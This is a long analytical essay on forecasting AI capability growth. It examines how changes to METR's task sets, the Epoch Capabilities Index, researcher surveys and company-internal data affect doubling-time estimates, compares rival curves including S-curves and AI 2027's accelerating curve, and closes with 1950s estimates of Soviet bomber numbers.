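Most of the new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals, but the estimates for early models fell and those for recent models rose, so growth looked faster. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are 986 days (2.7 years) apart, and the two-point doubling time between them is 172 days on the old tasks and 151 on the new ones. The revision multiplied the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.11 and the estimate for GPT-4 by 0.65, so the ratio between them grew by a factor of 1.71. This adds 0.29 doublings a year by the splice formula, and about four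 fifths of that comes from the lower figure for GPT-4.

Someone who took GPT-4's figure from an old chart and Opus 4.5's from the new one would get 167 days, which neither set of tasks gives. That is close to the old result because only the 11% rise in Opus 4.5's figure enters the calculation.

METR's fitted trends moved in the same direction. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR described this as 20% faster progress, but 20% is the fall in the doubling time, and the growth rate rose by 26%. The confidence intervals overlap (129 to 211 days and 107 to 161), but they show how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two sets share most of their tasks, so the intervals are a poor guide to whether the change of tasks mattered. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and so measure a slightly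 different trend.

For the whole period from 2019, the doubling time was 196 days both before and after the revision. This match does not show that the revision made no difference, because METR carried over the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Retesting them would have required large changes to the software that lets a model use tools. These early models have the most weight in the slope because they are furthest from the average date.

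An alternative is to measure growth up to GPT-4 on the old tasks and growth after it on the new ones. GPT-4's time horizon was 162 times GPT-2's on the old tasks, and Opus 4.5's was 91 times GPT-4's on the new ones. Multiplying the two ratios gives a doubling time of 179 days from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, while comparing GPT-2's old value directly with Opus 4.5's new one gives 187. Multiplying assumes that the new tasks would have lowered GPT-2's horizon by 35%, as they did GPT-4's, and the direct comparison assumes that they would not have changed it. The direct comparison may be more accurate, because GPT-2's two-second horizon depends on very short tasks and METR added none of those, but only retesting GPT-2 on the new tasks could confirm this.

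A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, discussed the revision alongside a claim that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold annual growth means doubling every 110 days. METR's old tasks already gave a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, so most of the difference between threefold and tenfold came from the choice of starting date. The new tasks gave a doubling time of 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year.

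### Separating the tasks from the software

Because METR changed two things at once, it ran some models in every combination. The table shows their time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

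The new software lowered o3's time horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones. Some of that difference is probably noise between runs. But METR found that on the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did better under the old software by more than chance would explain, perhaps because the old software's prompts suited them. METR concluded that the change in software explained a fairly small share of the revision, and that the change in tasks and random variation explained the rest.

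Even the comparison on the new tasks isn't quite uniform. METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on them with the old software, because the model was about to be withdrawn. If the old software raised GPT-4's result as much as it raised GPT-4o's on the new tasks, the corrected doubling time to Opus 4.5 would be about 145 days instead of 151.

### The November 2026 tasks

METR already described the larger set as nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR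 now puts the doubling time at 3.6 months.

METR's doubling times of 7, 4.3 and 3.6 months, in order of publication, each come from a different set of tasks. The first covers models since 2019, while the second (131 days) covers only those since 2023. The steady acceleration they seem to show may therefore partly reflect these changes in the data. Reports also differ on the first figure, which Newsroom America gives as four months.

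Shortening the doubling time from 4.3 months to 3.6 adds 0.54 doublings a year. To produce that whole increase, a change of tasks would have to raise the newest models' results relative to older models' by a factor of 1.45 if the trend covers one year, or 3.7 if it covers three and a half. For comparison, the January revision raised Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.71 relative to GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found acceleration, on three of four measures. The drop to 3.6 months adds to that evidence only to the extent that old and new models took the same tasks.

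It is also hard to guess whether the new tasks would raise or lower the results. In January, a set with more long tasks gave higher figures for recent models. But some of the November tasks call for judgement, and the models did badly on them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these would tend to lower the newest models' time horizons if METR counted them with the rest.

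### Errors in the human times

Time horizons also depend on the estimates of how long each task takes a person. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026, errors in those estimates could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time by less than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time moves so little because a factor of 2.3 that applies to every model cancels out of the splice formula. If failed attempts raised GPT-4's horizon by 28% and Opus 4.5's by 47%, only the ratio of 1.47 to 1.28, about 1.15, would affect the growth rate. That would add 0.07 doublings a year to a rate of 2.4, an increase of about 3%.

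An error that grows with task length distorts the trend, because later models' horizons depend on longer tasks. Suppose the people whose completion times set the lengths of METR's harder tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the short ones, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not rule out. The long tasks would then be recorded as half as long as they should be, and recent models' horizons would be halved too. Correcting for this would shorten the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 from 151 days to 131.

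There may also be an error in the other direction. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Among tasks of eight hours or more, it did so for 26 out of 31. The data source therefore shifts from measured times to experts' estimates as tasks get longer, and a chart of time horizons does not show where. If the estimates were 50% too high, and this inflated Opus 4.5's time horizon by the full 50% but did not affect GPT-4's, the true doubling time would be 166 days.

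When METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program in March 2026, recent models' time horizons changed more than earlier models' did, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Opus 4.5 now has a time horizon of 293 minutes and GPT-4 has one of about 4 minutes, which gives a doubling time of roughly 160 days. Anyone who updated only one of the two figures would have been comparing a corrected estimate with an uncorrected one.

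### Linking tests through common models

METR keeps one kind of measurement and replaces the tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead combines results from many separate tests. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It resembles item response theory, which exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. The expected score of model $m$ on test $b$ is

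$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big).$$

This is the same logistic curve as before, with $C_m$ for the model's capability and $D_b$ for the test's difficulty. It adds a slope, $\alpha_b$, which lets scores rise more sharply with capability on some tests than on others. The computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones.

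An example shows how this works for models with no test in common. Suppose an old test and a new one both have a slope of 1, and the old test has a difficulty of 0. An early model scores 27% on the old test, so its capability is −1. A second model scores 88% on the old test, so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on the new test, so that test's difficulty is 3. A third model takes only the new test and scores 50%, so its capability is also 3, four units above the early model's. This comparison depends entirely on the second model, the only one that took both tests.

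The scores alone do not determine the scale, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one test, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and measured everything else relative to it. The published index uses the same kind of scale with different numbers.

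Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They excluded models with results on three tests or fewer, because those models do little to connect one test with another. They estimated that the leading models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). They also fitted a formula that converts capability into METR's time horizon, which implies that the horizon doubles about every four months. As with METR's time horizons, the calculation does not use release dates.

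### When the overlap is thin

In the example, any error in the second model's scores shifts the new test and every model measured on it. If both tests have 100 questions, sampling error alone gives the link a standard error of about 0.38 units. Nine linking models with independent errors would reduce that to 0.13. Link errors accumulate like the lasting shocks in a random walk, so a record that passes through five tests, with one linking model at each of the four joins, would have a standard error of 0.76 from the links.

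Adding more linking models does not help if they are all unusual in the same way. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. If only Claude models had scores on both tests, the coding test would look too easy relative to the image test. The capability estimate for any other company's model with a score on only the coding test would then be too low.

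Good links between tests are scarce because developers usually introduce a harder test when the best models are close to full marks on the old one, and those same models often score near zero on the replacement. Neither score helps much in estimating how much harder the new test is. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests because most of the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. That could also make the newest models look more capable than they are, unless their results on other tests keep the estimate down.

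The method also predicts scores better when a test has more results. On average, it accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on tests with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. But a very close fit to a few results is weak evidence. FrontierMath scores accounted for 97% of the variation in METR's time horizons, but only about ten models had results for both.

Because the method estimates everything together, new results for one model can change the scores of others that nobody has retested, so index values downloaded a year apart may not be comparable. Comparison is also harder because the index has more than one version. On OpenAI's internal version, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT.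 Epoch AI's figure is 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference could come from the version, the starting date or the models.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In surveys, the source can change when the question is reworded or different people are asked. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked authors at leading AI conferences when machines would outperform people. One version of the question was when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was when machines could fully automate all occupations. The table gives the years by which the typical respondent thought there was a 50% chance of each happening.

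| Survey | Responses | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023, the answers to the questions about tasks and occupations were 69 years apart, even though an occupation consists of tasks and the two questions ought to get similar answers. Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast moved 14 years earlier for tasks and 22 years earlier for occupations. Comparing the 2016 answer about occupations with the 2023 answer about tasks would show a shift of 91 years, most of it due to the difference in wording.

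The sample also changed, from authors at two machine learning conferences in the 2016 and 2022 surveys to authors at six publication venues in 2023. The forecast for tasks moved by one year between the first two surveys and by 13 years between the last two. ChatGPT came out between the last two, so respondents plausibly did change their minds, but comparing only authors from the original two conferences would measure that change most clearly.

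### Sea temperatures in 1945

A change in data source went uncorrected in sea-surface temperature records for decades. Global sea-surface temperatures seemed to drop by about 0.3°C in late 1945. In 2008, David Thompson and colleagues argued that most of the drop came from a change in whose ships took the measurements. From 1942 to August 1945, about 80% of the readings came from American ships, which mostly measured water drawn in to cool the engines. Those readings tend to be slightly too warm. After the war, the American share fell to about 30% and the British share rose from 5% to about half. British crews mostly hauled up water in uninsulated buckets, and it cooled on the way.

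On an ordinary scale, the splice error in the yearly trend is the jump divided by the number of years between snapshots. A comparison of 1944 with 1954 would include a false cooling of 0.03°C a year, about four times the average rate of warming over the twentieth century. Over a hundred years, the same jump would produce a false cooling of 0.003°C a year. Thompson and colleagues could identify the jump because the record was monthly and because temperatures on land showed no similar drop. Two snapshots ten years apart would not have shown when the jump happened or why.

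### Figures from inside AI companies

The mix of tasks in records of real work can change even when the method stays the same. This may have affected the rising success rates OpenAI reported for agents on its own research tasks. According to the iXBT report, the company warned that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

The possible effect is large, because success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If a team's work consisted only of these two types, and the share of monitoring rose from 10% to 40%, its overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. If researchers instead responded to better agents by giving them harder work, the overall rate could understate the improvement. Reporting success separately for each type of task, and using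 fixed shares to calculate the overall rate, would remove most of this problem.

Test results and results from real work differ too much to join in one trend. Naam estimates that, at 80% reliability, agents could handle tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Time horizons inferred from test scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 18 months of growth at METR's current rate. A record that switched from test results to OpenAI's internal data would show ability falling unless it covered more than 18 months.

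Changing which models are included can have a similar effect. In November 2026, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal index that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released. Both figures estimate the same acceleration, so the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is not a further speed-up. METR's 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes both.

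OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute, but outsiders have had to infer the figure for most leading models since. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates for the company's models had typically been too high. If the estimate for a 2026 model is three times too high and GPT-3's figure is correct, the growth rate calculated from the two over six years is too high by 0.26 doublings a year.

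Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ operations. That is less than 2.5 doublings above the middle of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4 in about three years, while the long-run trend of one doubling every 7.2 months would have given five. But this comparison itself splices one company's own figure with an outside estimate for another company's model. We can infer little from it about the largest training runs of 2026, which other companies may have carried out.

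### Repairing a splice

The most useful remedy is overlap, meaning cases or dates measured by both methods, and it has to cover the whole range of the data. In METR's table, the figures for the five newer models rose by about 23% on average, while those for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by almost half. The typical change across all seven models was a fall of only 4%, so a forecaster looking for a single conversion factor might wrongly decide that none was needed. An overlap of only recent models would have suggested raising GPT-4's figure when it should have gone down.

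Old cases are easiest to remeasure while they are still available. METR ran GPT-4 on the new tasks shortly before the model was withdrawn, and some other models on its list were already unavailable. An evaluator expecting a new test can run the oldest available models on it first. Models with published weights are safer long-term reference points because anyone can store a copy.

Publishing both the old and new series lets readers check which figures are comparable. METR keeps its original time horizons on the same page as the current ones, with a dated list of additions and corrections. Without the old figures, readers can mistake a revision for a real change. When the CIA sharply raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending in 1976, for example, readers could have thought the spending itself had jumped.

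If a comparison has to cross a splice, its error needs an extra term. Let $s_f$ be the standard deviation of the shift between methods, in doublings. The variance of the two-point growth rate is then

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{2s^2}{T^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{T} + \frac{s_f^2}{T^2}.$$

The seven changes in METR's table have a standard deviation of 0.65 doublings. For the comparison of GPT-4's old figure with Opus 4.5's new one, that spread alone gives the 167-day doubling time a 95% range of about 130 to 230 days, using the larger multiplier needed for such a small sample. From GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, the longer span narrows the range to about 167 to 213 days. Both ranges are rough because the two versions of GPT-4 probably share some of their errors. The second range also assumes that GPT-2's figure would have shifted about as much as those of the retested models, none of which is older than GPT-4.

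## Has AI progress accelerated? Rival curves through the same points

In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR suggested that growth in time horizons might have sped up in 2024, from one doubling every seven months to roughly one every three. They based this on only about six models. Forecasters have since fitted straight lines, broken lines, S-curves and curves that reach infinity to much the same data. Several of these curves are close together over the years that METR has measured but far apart a few years later.

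### The speed-up of 2024

Later models allow a simple check. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 56 minutes on METR's original tasks. Over the next nine months, a seven-month doubling time would have raised that to 2.3 hours, and a three-month doubling time to 7.4 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 4.8 hours on the same tasks. That is 2.4 doublings, compared with forecasts of 1.3 and 3.0. The trend from the six models gave the better forecast, although it overstated the pace.

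The size of the speed-up depends on when you assume the faster period began. The table below splits the record from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 at each of four models in turn, using the original tasks throughout.

| Model at the break | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 203 days | 172 days | 1.2 times |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 216 days | 147 days | 1.5 times |
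| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 236 days | 113 days | 2.1 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 206 days | 115 days | 1.8 times |

Growth was faster after the break in every row, by between 20% and 110%. The range is wide mainly because growth was slow between March 2023 and May 2024, when these models' horizons rose only from 5.4 minutes to 9.2. A break at GPT-4o puts that whole slow period before the break. Even with that break, if the three readings had independent errors of one doubling each, the change in the growth rate would be only about 1.6 times its standard error. A convincing case for acceleration needs more models or other tests.

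*METR Time Horizons*, the LessWrong post on tenfold yearly growth, covered models from both 2024 and 2025. It noted that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had also begun to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. It acknowledged that the faster trend might be an artefact of METR's coding tasks, since AI companies put so much of their effort into coding.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. The curves ranged from the simplest, a straight line, to a hyperbola from Kremer's theory of population growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Those in between included a line with one possible bend, a quadratic, an exponential and two other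 curves that steepen over time. Because the time horizon was in logarithms, fitting an exponential to it meant that its growth rate also grew exponentially.

The eighth candidate was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024.

A curve with more parameters usually fits past data better, so the researchers scored each curve on data that had not been used to fit it. They fitted the curve to the early data, predicted all the later data, then added one more observation and repeated. They decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, because frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. One version filled in daily values between record-setting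 models, so that months with many releases got no extra weight.

The two separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The broad conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

A single straight line described the WeirdML results best, with no sign of acceleration. WeirdML allows models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. But the record included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real change. The three measures that did accelerate also focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Companies can use these checks in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding correct answers, so progress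 on these tasks may be a poor guide to progress on tasks that are harder to grade.

Several of the other upward-bending curves did nearly as well as the two lines on individual measures. A curve remained among the best performers if removing a single observation (or a tenth of the daily values) put it ahead of the winner in at least 5% of cases. Epoch AI calls this check approximate and concludes that the data do not determine a precise growth rate.

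A six-month test is practical with so short a record, but it is poor at separating curves whose differences matter most for long forecasts. If two curves start at today's growth rate, and one keeps that rate while the other's rises each year by one doubling per year, they will be only an eighth of a doubling apart after six months but eight doublings apart after four years.

The winning two-line description also relied on hindsight. The tests on the ECI began from data up to June 2024, before any reasoning models had come out, so nobody could have fitted a line to them then. The description predicted well once these models existed, but that does not show that anyone could have forecast the break or can forecast the next one.

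### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the METR data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and began with a single S-curve:

$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2).$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, $d$ is the release date, $\gamma$ is the ceiling, and the two values of $\delta$ set the steepness and timing. The best fit had its inflection point, where growth in minutes per year is fastest, on 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted a logistic curve, but the inflection point was far in the future, and METR used this to argue against an early plateau.

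METR fitted its curve by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes. If a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of two minutes instead of two seconds, it is off by nearly six doublings but only about two minutes. If it gives GPT-5 158 minutes instead of 138, it is off by just 0.2 doublings but by 20 minutes, so the squared error in minutes is about 100 times as large as GPT-2's. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models.

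Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But 5 minutes is roughly GPT-4's whole time horizon, and they calculated both errors on the data they had used for fitting. They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecast was.

Their second model treats ability as the product of two technologies:

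$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big[1+\gamma_2\, r(d)\big].$$

The base model's ability $b$ and the reasoning ability $r$ each follow an S-curve, and $r$ counts only for reasoning models. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for $b$ and 6 June 2026 for $r$. Ge and colleagues suggest that rapid gains in reasoning kept overall ability growing after the base had begun to level off.

They also proved a result about a simpler model, the product of $k$ S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, all $k$ technologies are growing almost exponentially, so the product grows about $k$ times as fast as one of them. Each technology stops contributing to growth as it levels off, and after the last inflection point the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling. A series of staggered technologies can therefore resemble one long exponential. On a logarithmic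 scale, though, this product's growth can only slow down, while the fitted model's can speed up for a time because reasoning adds a new term partway through the record.

Later measurements count against the single S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On the original tasks, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes that August, so a curve that passes near both has a ceiling of roughly four hours. Opus 4.5 exceeded that in November 2025. According to Understanding AI, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, twice that of GPT-5.2 two months earlier. The change of tasks in January 2026 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, far too little to explain the difference.

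The two-part model did better but was also too low. Its projection stayed close to METR's until about 3 July 2026. A line with a 207-day doubling time, started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-5, reaches only five to seven hours by that date. By May, the low end of METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview was already 8.5 hours. So the plateau forecast and the seven-month exponential were probably both too low before they diverged.

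The model also limits later growth. In the model, the base was already above half its ceiling on 6 June 2026 and reasoning was exactly at half, so neither factor could double again and the total, then about seven hours, would always stay under 28 hours. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has since estimated from Anthropic's internal test scores that the strongest models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate is indirect, but METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months does not suggest a plateau either.

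These results are stronger evidence against the fitted dates and ceilings than against the underlying idea. Ge and colleagues expected a plateau only if no new breakthrough arrived, and a supporter could attribute the growth of 2026 to one. But with that exception, forecasters can't use the theory to date a slowdown unless they can predict breakthroughs.

### AI 2027 and curves that reach infinity

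AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, went the other way. Its timeline forecast gave substantial weight to a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $d$ months, all the later ones together take a finite time:

$$d + 0.9d + 0.81d + \dots = 10d.$$

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after $10d$ months, whatever its starting value. The blogger titotal made this a central objection in a June 2025 critique, and argued that the authors had given too little reason, in theory or in past data, to expect such a curve.

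One argument for some upward bend comes from Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, which explains that a model able to plan and correct its own errors over several weeks may need few new skills to work for several months. Going from one month to two would then be easier than going from one hour to two. This makes it plausible that doublings will get faster, but doesn't show how much faster.

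The 10% version fits the whole record badly. If the curve passes through GPT-2 and GPT-4, its first doubling takes 9.1 months and the next one after GPT-4 takes 4.2, so the horizon becomes infinite in September 2026. By the release of Opus 4.5, the curve would have risen 13.8 doublings above GPT-4, but the actual rise on the original tasks was 5.7. AI 2027 started its curve from recent data, so this comparison tests the curve's shape, not the published forecast.

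An accelerating curve of the same shape is hard to rule out from recent data alone. Suppose the horizon's doubling time was four months in March 2025 and then fell by 10% with each doubling. By November 2026 the horizon would have doubled 6.6 times, compared with 5.6 times under steady growth with a 3.6-month doubling time. The difference is about one doubling, and a single measurement could be wrong by that much. But the accelerating curve reaches infinity in July 2028, while the steady one goes through only about 5.6 more doublings between November 2026 and then.

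By some measures, AI 2027 has proved too fast. According to Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, its original fast scenario had models completing tasks that take months by late 2026. Todd's 30 to 40 hours is about a working week, so by that estimate the scenario overstated task length by at least a factor of four. Its authors have since revised their forecasts. But thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers AI's effect on AI research to be several months ahead of the scenario. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

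### METR's assessment of Anthropic

That view relies on a study that METR staff carried out inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to test scores for unreleased models, data on training and about 15 interviews. They estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) using the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

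A speed-up ratio depends on the earlier rate as much as the later one. The redrawn charts in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong comment thread, show the newer models gaining 27 to 29 points a year. At 29 points, a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier rate of about 15. If Anthropic's normal rate had been 19, the ratio would be only 1.5. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, Infobae reports. Descriptions of the baseline also vary. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as comparing the past year with the two years from October 2023, which include five months before the March 2024 starting point.

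Much of the argument has been about Claude Mythos Preview. *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* examined whether its unusually high score was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. Suppose the index normally rises by 15 points a year. A single jump of about 14 points would make growth over one year look 1.9 times as fast. If the models are evenly spaced and the jump comes halfway through the year, a jump of only 9 points would have the same effect on the slope of a fitted line. Growth would then return to 15 points a year, and a forecast of 29 would be nearly double the actual rise.

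Unreleased models help to separate these explanations. METR included three recent ones, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With only public models, thezvi writes, one could argue that progress jumped at Mythos and otherwise kept the same pace, but the internal models rule that out. Including them raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. They have a large influence because they come at the end of the record, so their dates matter too. Dating internal models by the end of training and public models by their release would make the final stretch of the curve too steep.

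dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart under other assumptions. With a jump at Mythos and a change of slope at the same time, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to affect Anthropic's research before the slope changed gave 1.69. These are informal fits to a published chart, but they suggest that a jump explains only part of the acceleration. Fitting only the smaller models gave 34.8 points a year, which can't continue for long, because those models would soon overtake the larger Mythos ones.

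A different objection concerns the choice of company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the 2024 break in the ECI was mainly a speed-up by OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic did not speed up until late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and the change shows in the ordinary ECI without any internal models. The frontier has therefore not doubled its pace twice. Anthropic may have gained later from the large-scale reasoning training that had helped OpenAI in 2024.

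METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration, but did not establish how much AI itself contributed. Forecasters cannot tell from a test score which explanation is right, because each could produce the same rise.

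Outsiders also cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public case therefore rests mainly on the AECI, although METR's confidence is partly based on the removed evidence.

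### Success rates on real research work

Naam objects to test results partly because he found much shorter horizons in company data. He also objects that the length of task OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. The slower growth is the more serious problem for a forecaster, because horizons that were shorter by a constant factor would still have the same doubling time. METR had expected shorter horizons, because specialists can be up to ten times as fast as the people it timed on its tasks.

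In OpenAI's figures, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures allow a rough comparison at two success rates. If we assume that each group lies at the geometric mean of its range's endpoints (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and that METR's logistic curve applies, each month's two success rates are enough to determine its curve.

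| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same four percentages give rapid progress at 50% reliability and very little at 80%, because success fell less steeply with task length in October than in March. The 80% result is much less secure, since it depends on extending the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the two groups. If the October figure for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% length would have been 24 minutes and its doubling time under eight months. The 50% length would have been 139 minutes instead of 133.

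Naam had more detailed monthly data, so his finding about the 80% standard is stronger than this calculation. Both remain somewhat uncertain because he adjusted OpenAI's figures for ambiguous or impossible tasks, OpenAI changed its method between its September and November reports, and staff may have changed which tasks they delegated.

Two measurements, from March and October, can show improvement but not acceleration. A five-month doubling time is longer than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months and shorter than its original estimate of seven. Without a comparable figure from 2025, nobody can tell from these numbers whether work inside OpenAI has sped up.

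### Which claims survive

The best-supported claim is that progress on programming and mathematics tests has been faster since 2024 than before. It holds for every break date in the table of time horizons and for three of Epoch AI's four measures. The size of the speed-up is much less certain. Pairs of METR's results put it at 1.2 to 2.1 times, while Epoch AI's comparison of reasoning models with other models puts it at two to three times. The WeirdML result and Naam's data are good reasons not to extend the claim to all work.

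Anthropic's further speed-up since October 2025 still appears with a different break date and with a jump at Mythos, although its size falls from 1.9 to between 1.6 and 1.7. It holds up less well in a different sample. OpenAI's estimate of the growth rate for leading models since August 2025 is only 17% above Epoch AI's rate since late 2024, although the two estimates use different versions of the index. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version includes more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on advanced mathematics, so the choice of version may explain part of Anthropic's lead in growth. The evidence therefore does not establish that the pace doubled a second time across the whole frontier.

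Later results have ruled out a curve that levels off at about four hours, but they have not settled whether growth since 2024 is steady at a new rate or still speeding up. Forecasters can use almost any of the remaining curves for the next six months. A forecast for 2028 depends more on which curve they choose than on any measurement made so far.

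## Defence planning: counting Soviet weapons and forecasting military technology

Nobody will know until 2028 which curve for AI was the right one to extend. Defence planners have faced the same problem since the 1950s, forecasting Soviet forces and new weapons from a handful of observations, and for most of those forecasts, the dates they were made for have passed.

### Ten bombers over Moscow

American intelligence had few ways to count Soviet weapons in the 1950s, and military parades were among the best. At the May Day parade of 1954, observers in Moscow saw one example of a new long-range jet bomber, later called the Bison. During rehearsals for the 1955 parade they saw as many as ten in the air at once.

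*NSC Briefing* (1955), prepared for the National Security Council that April, gives the US Air Force's reasoning. If ten bombers could fly together, at least 17 must exist, so production had probably begun in August 1954, about a year earlier than expected. From this the Air Force projected that the Soviet Union would have built 55 bombers by the end of 1955 and 247 by the end of 1957. The previous estimate was 50 in service by mid-1957.

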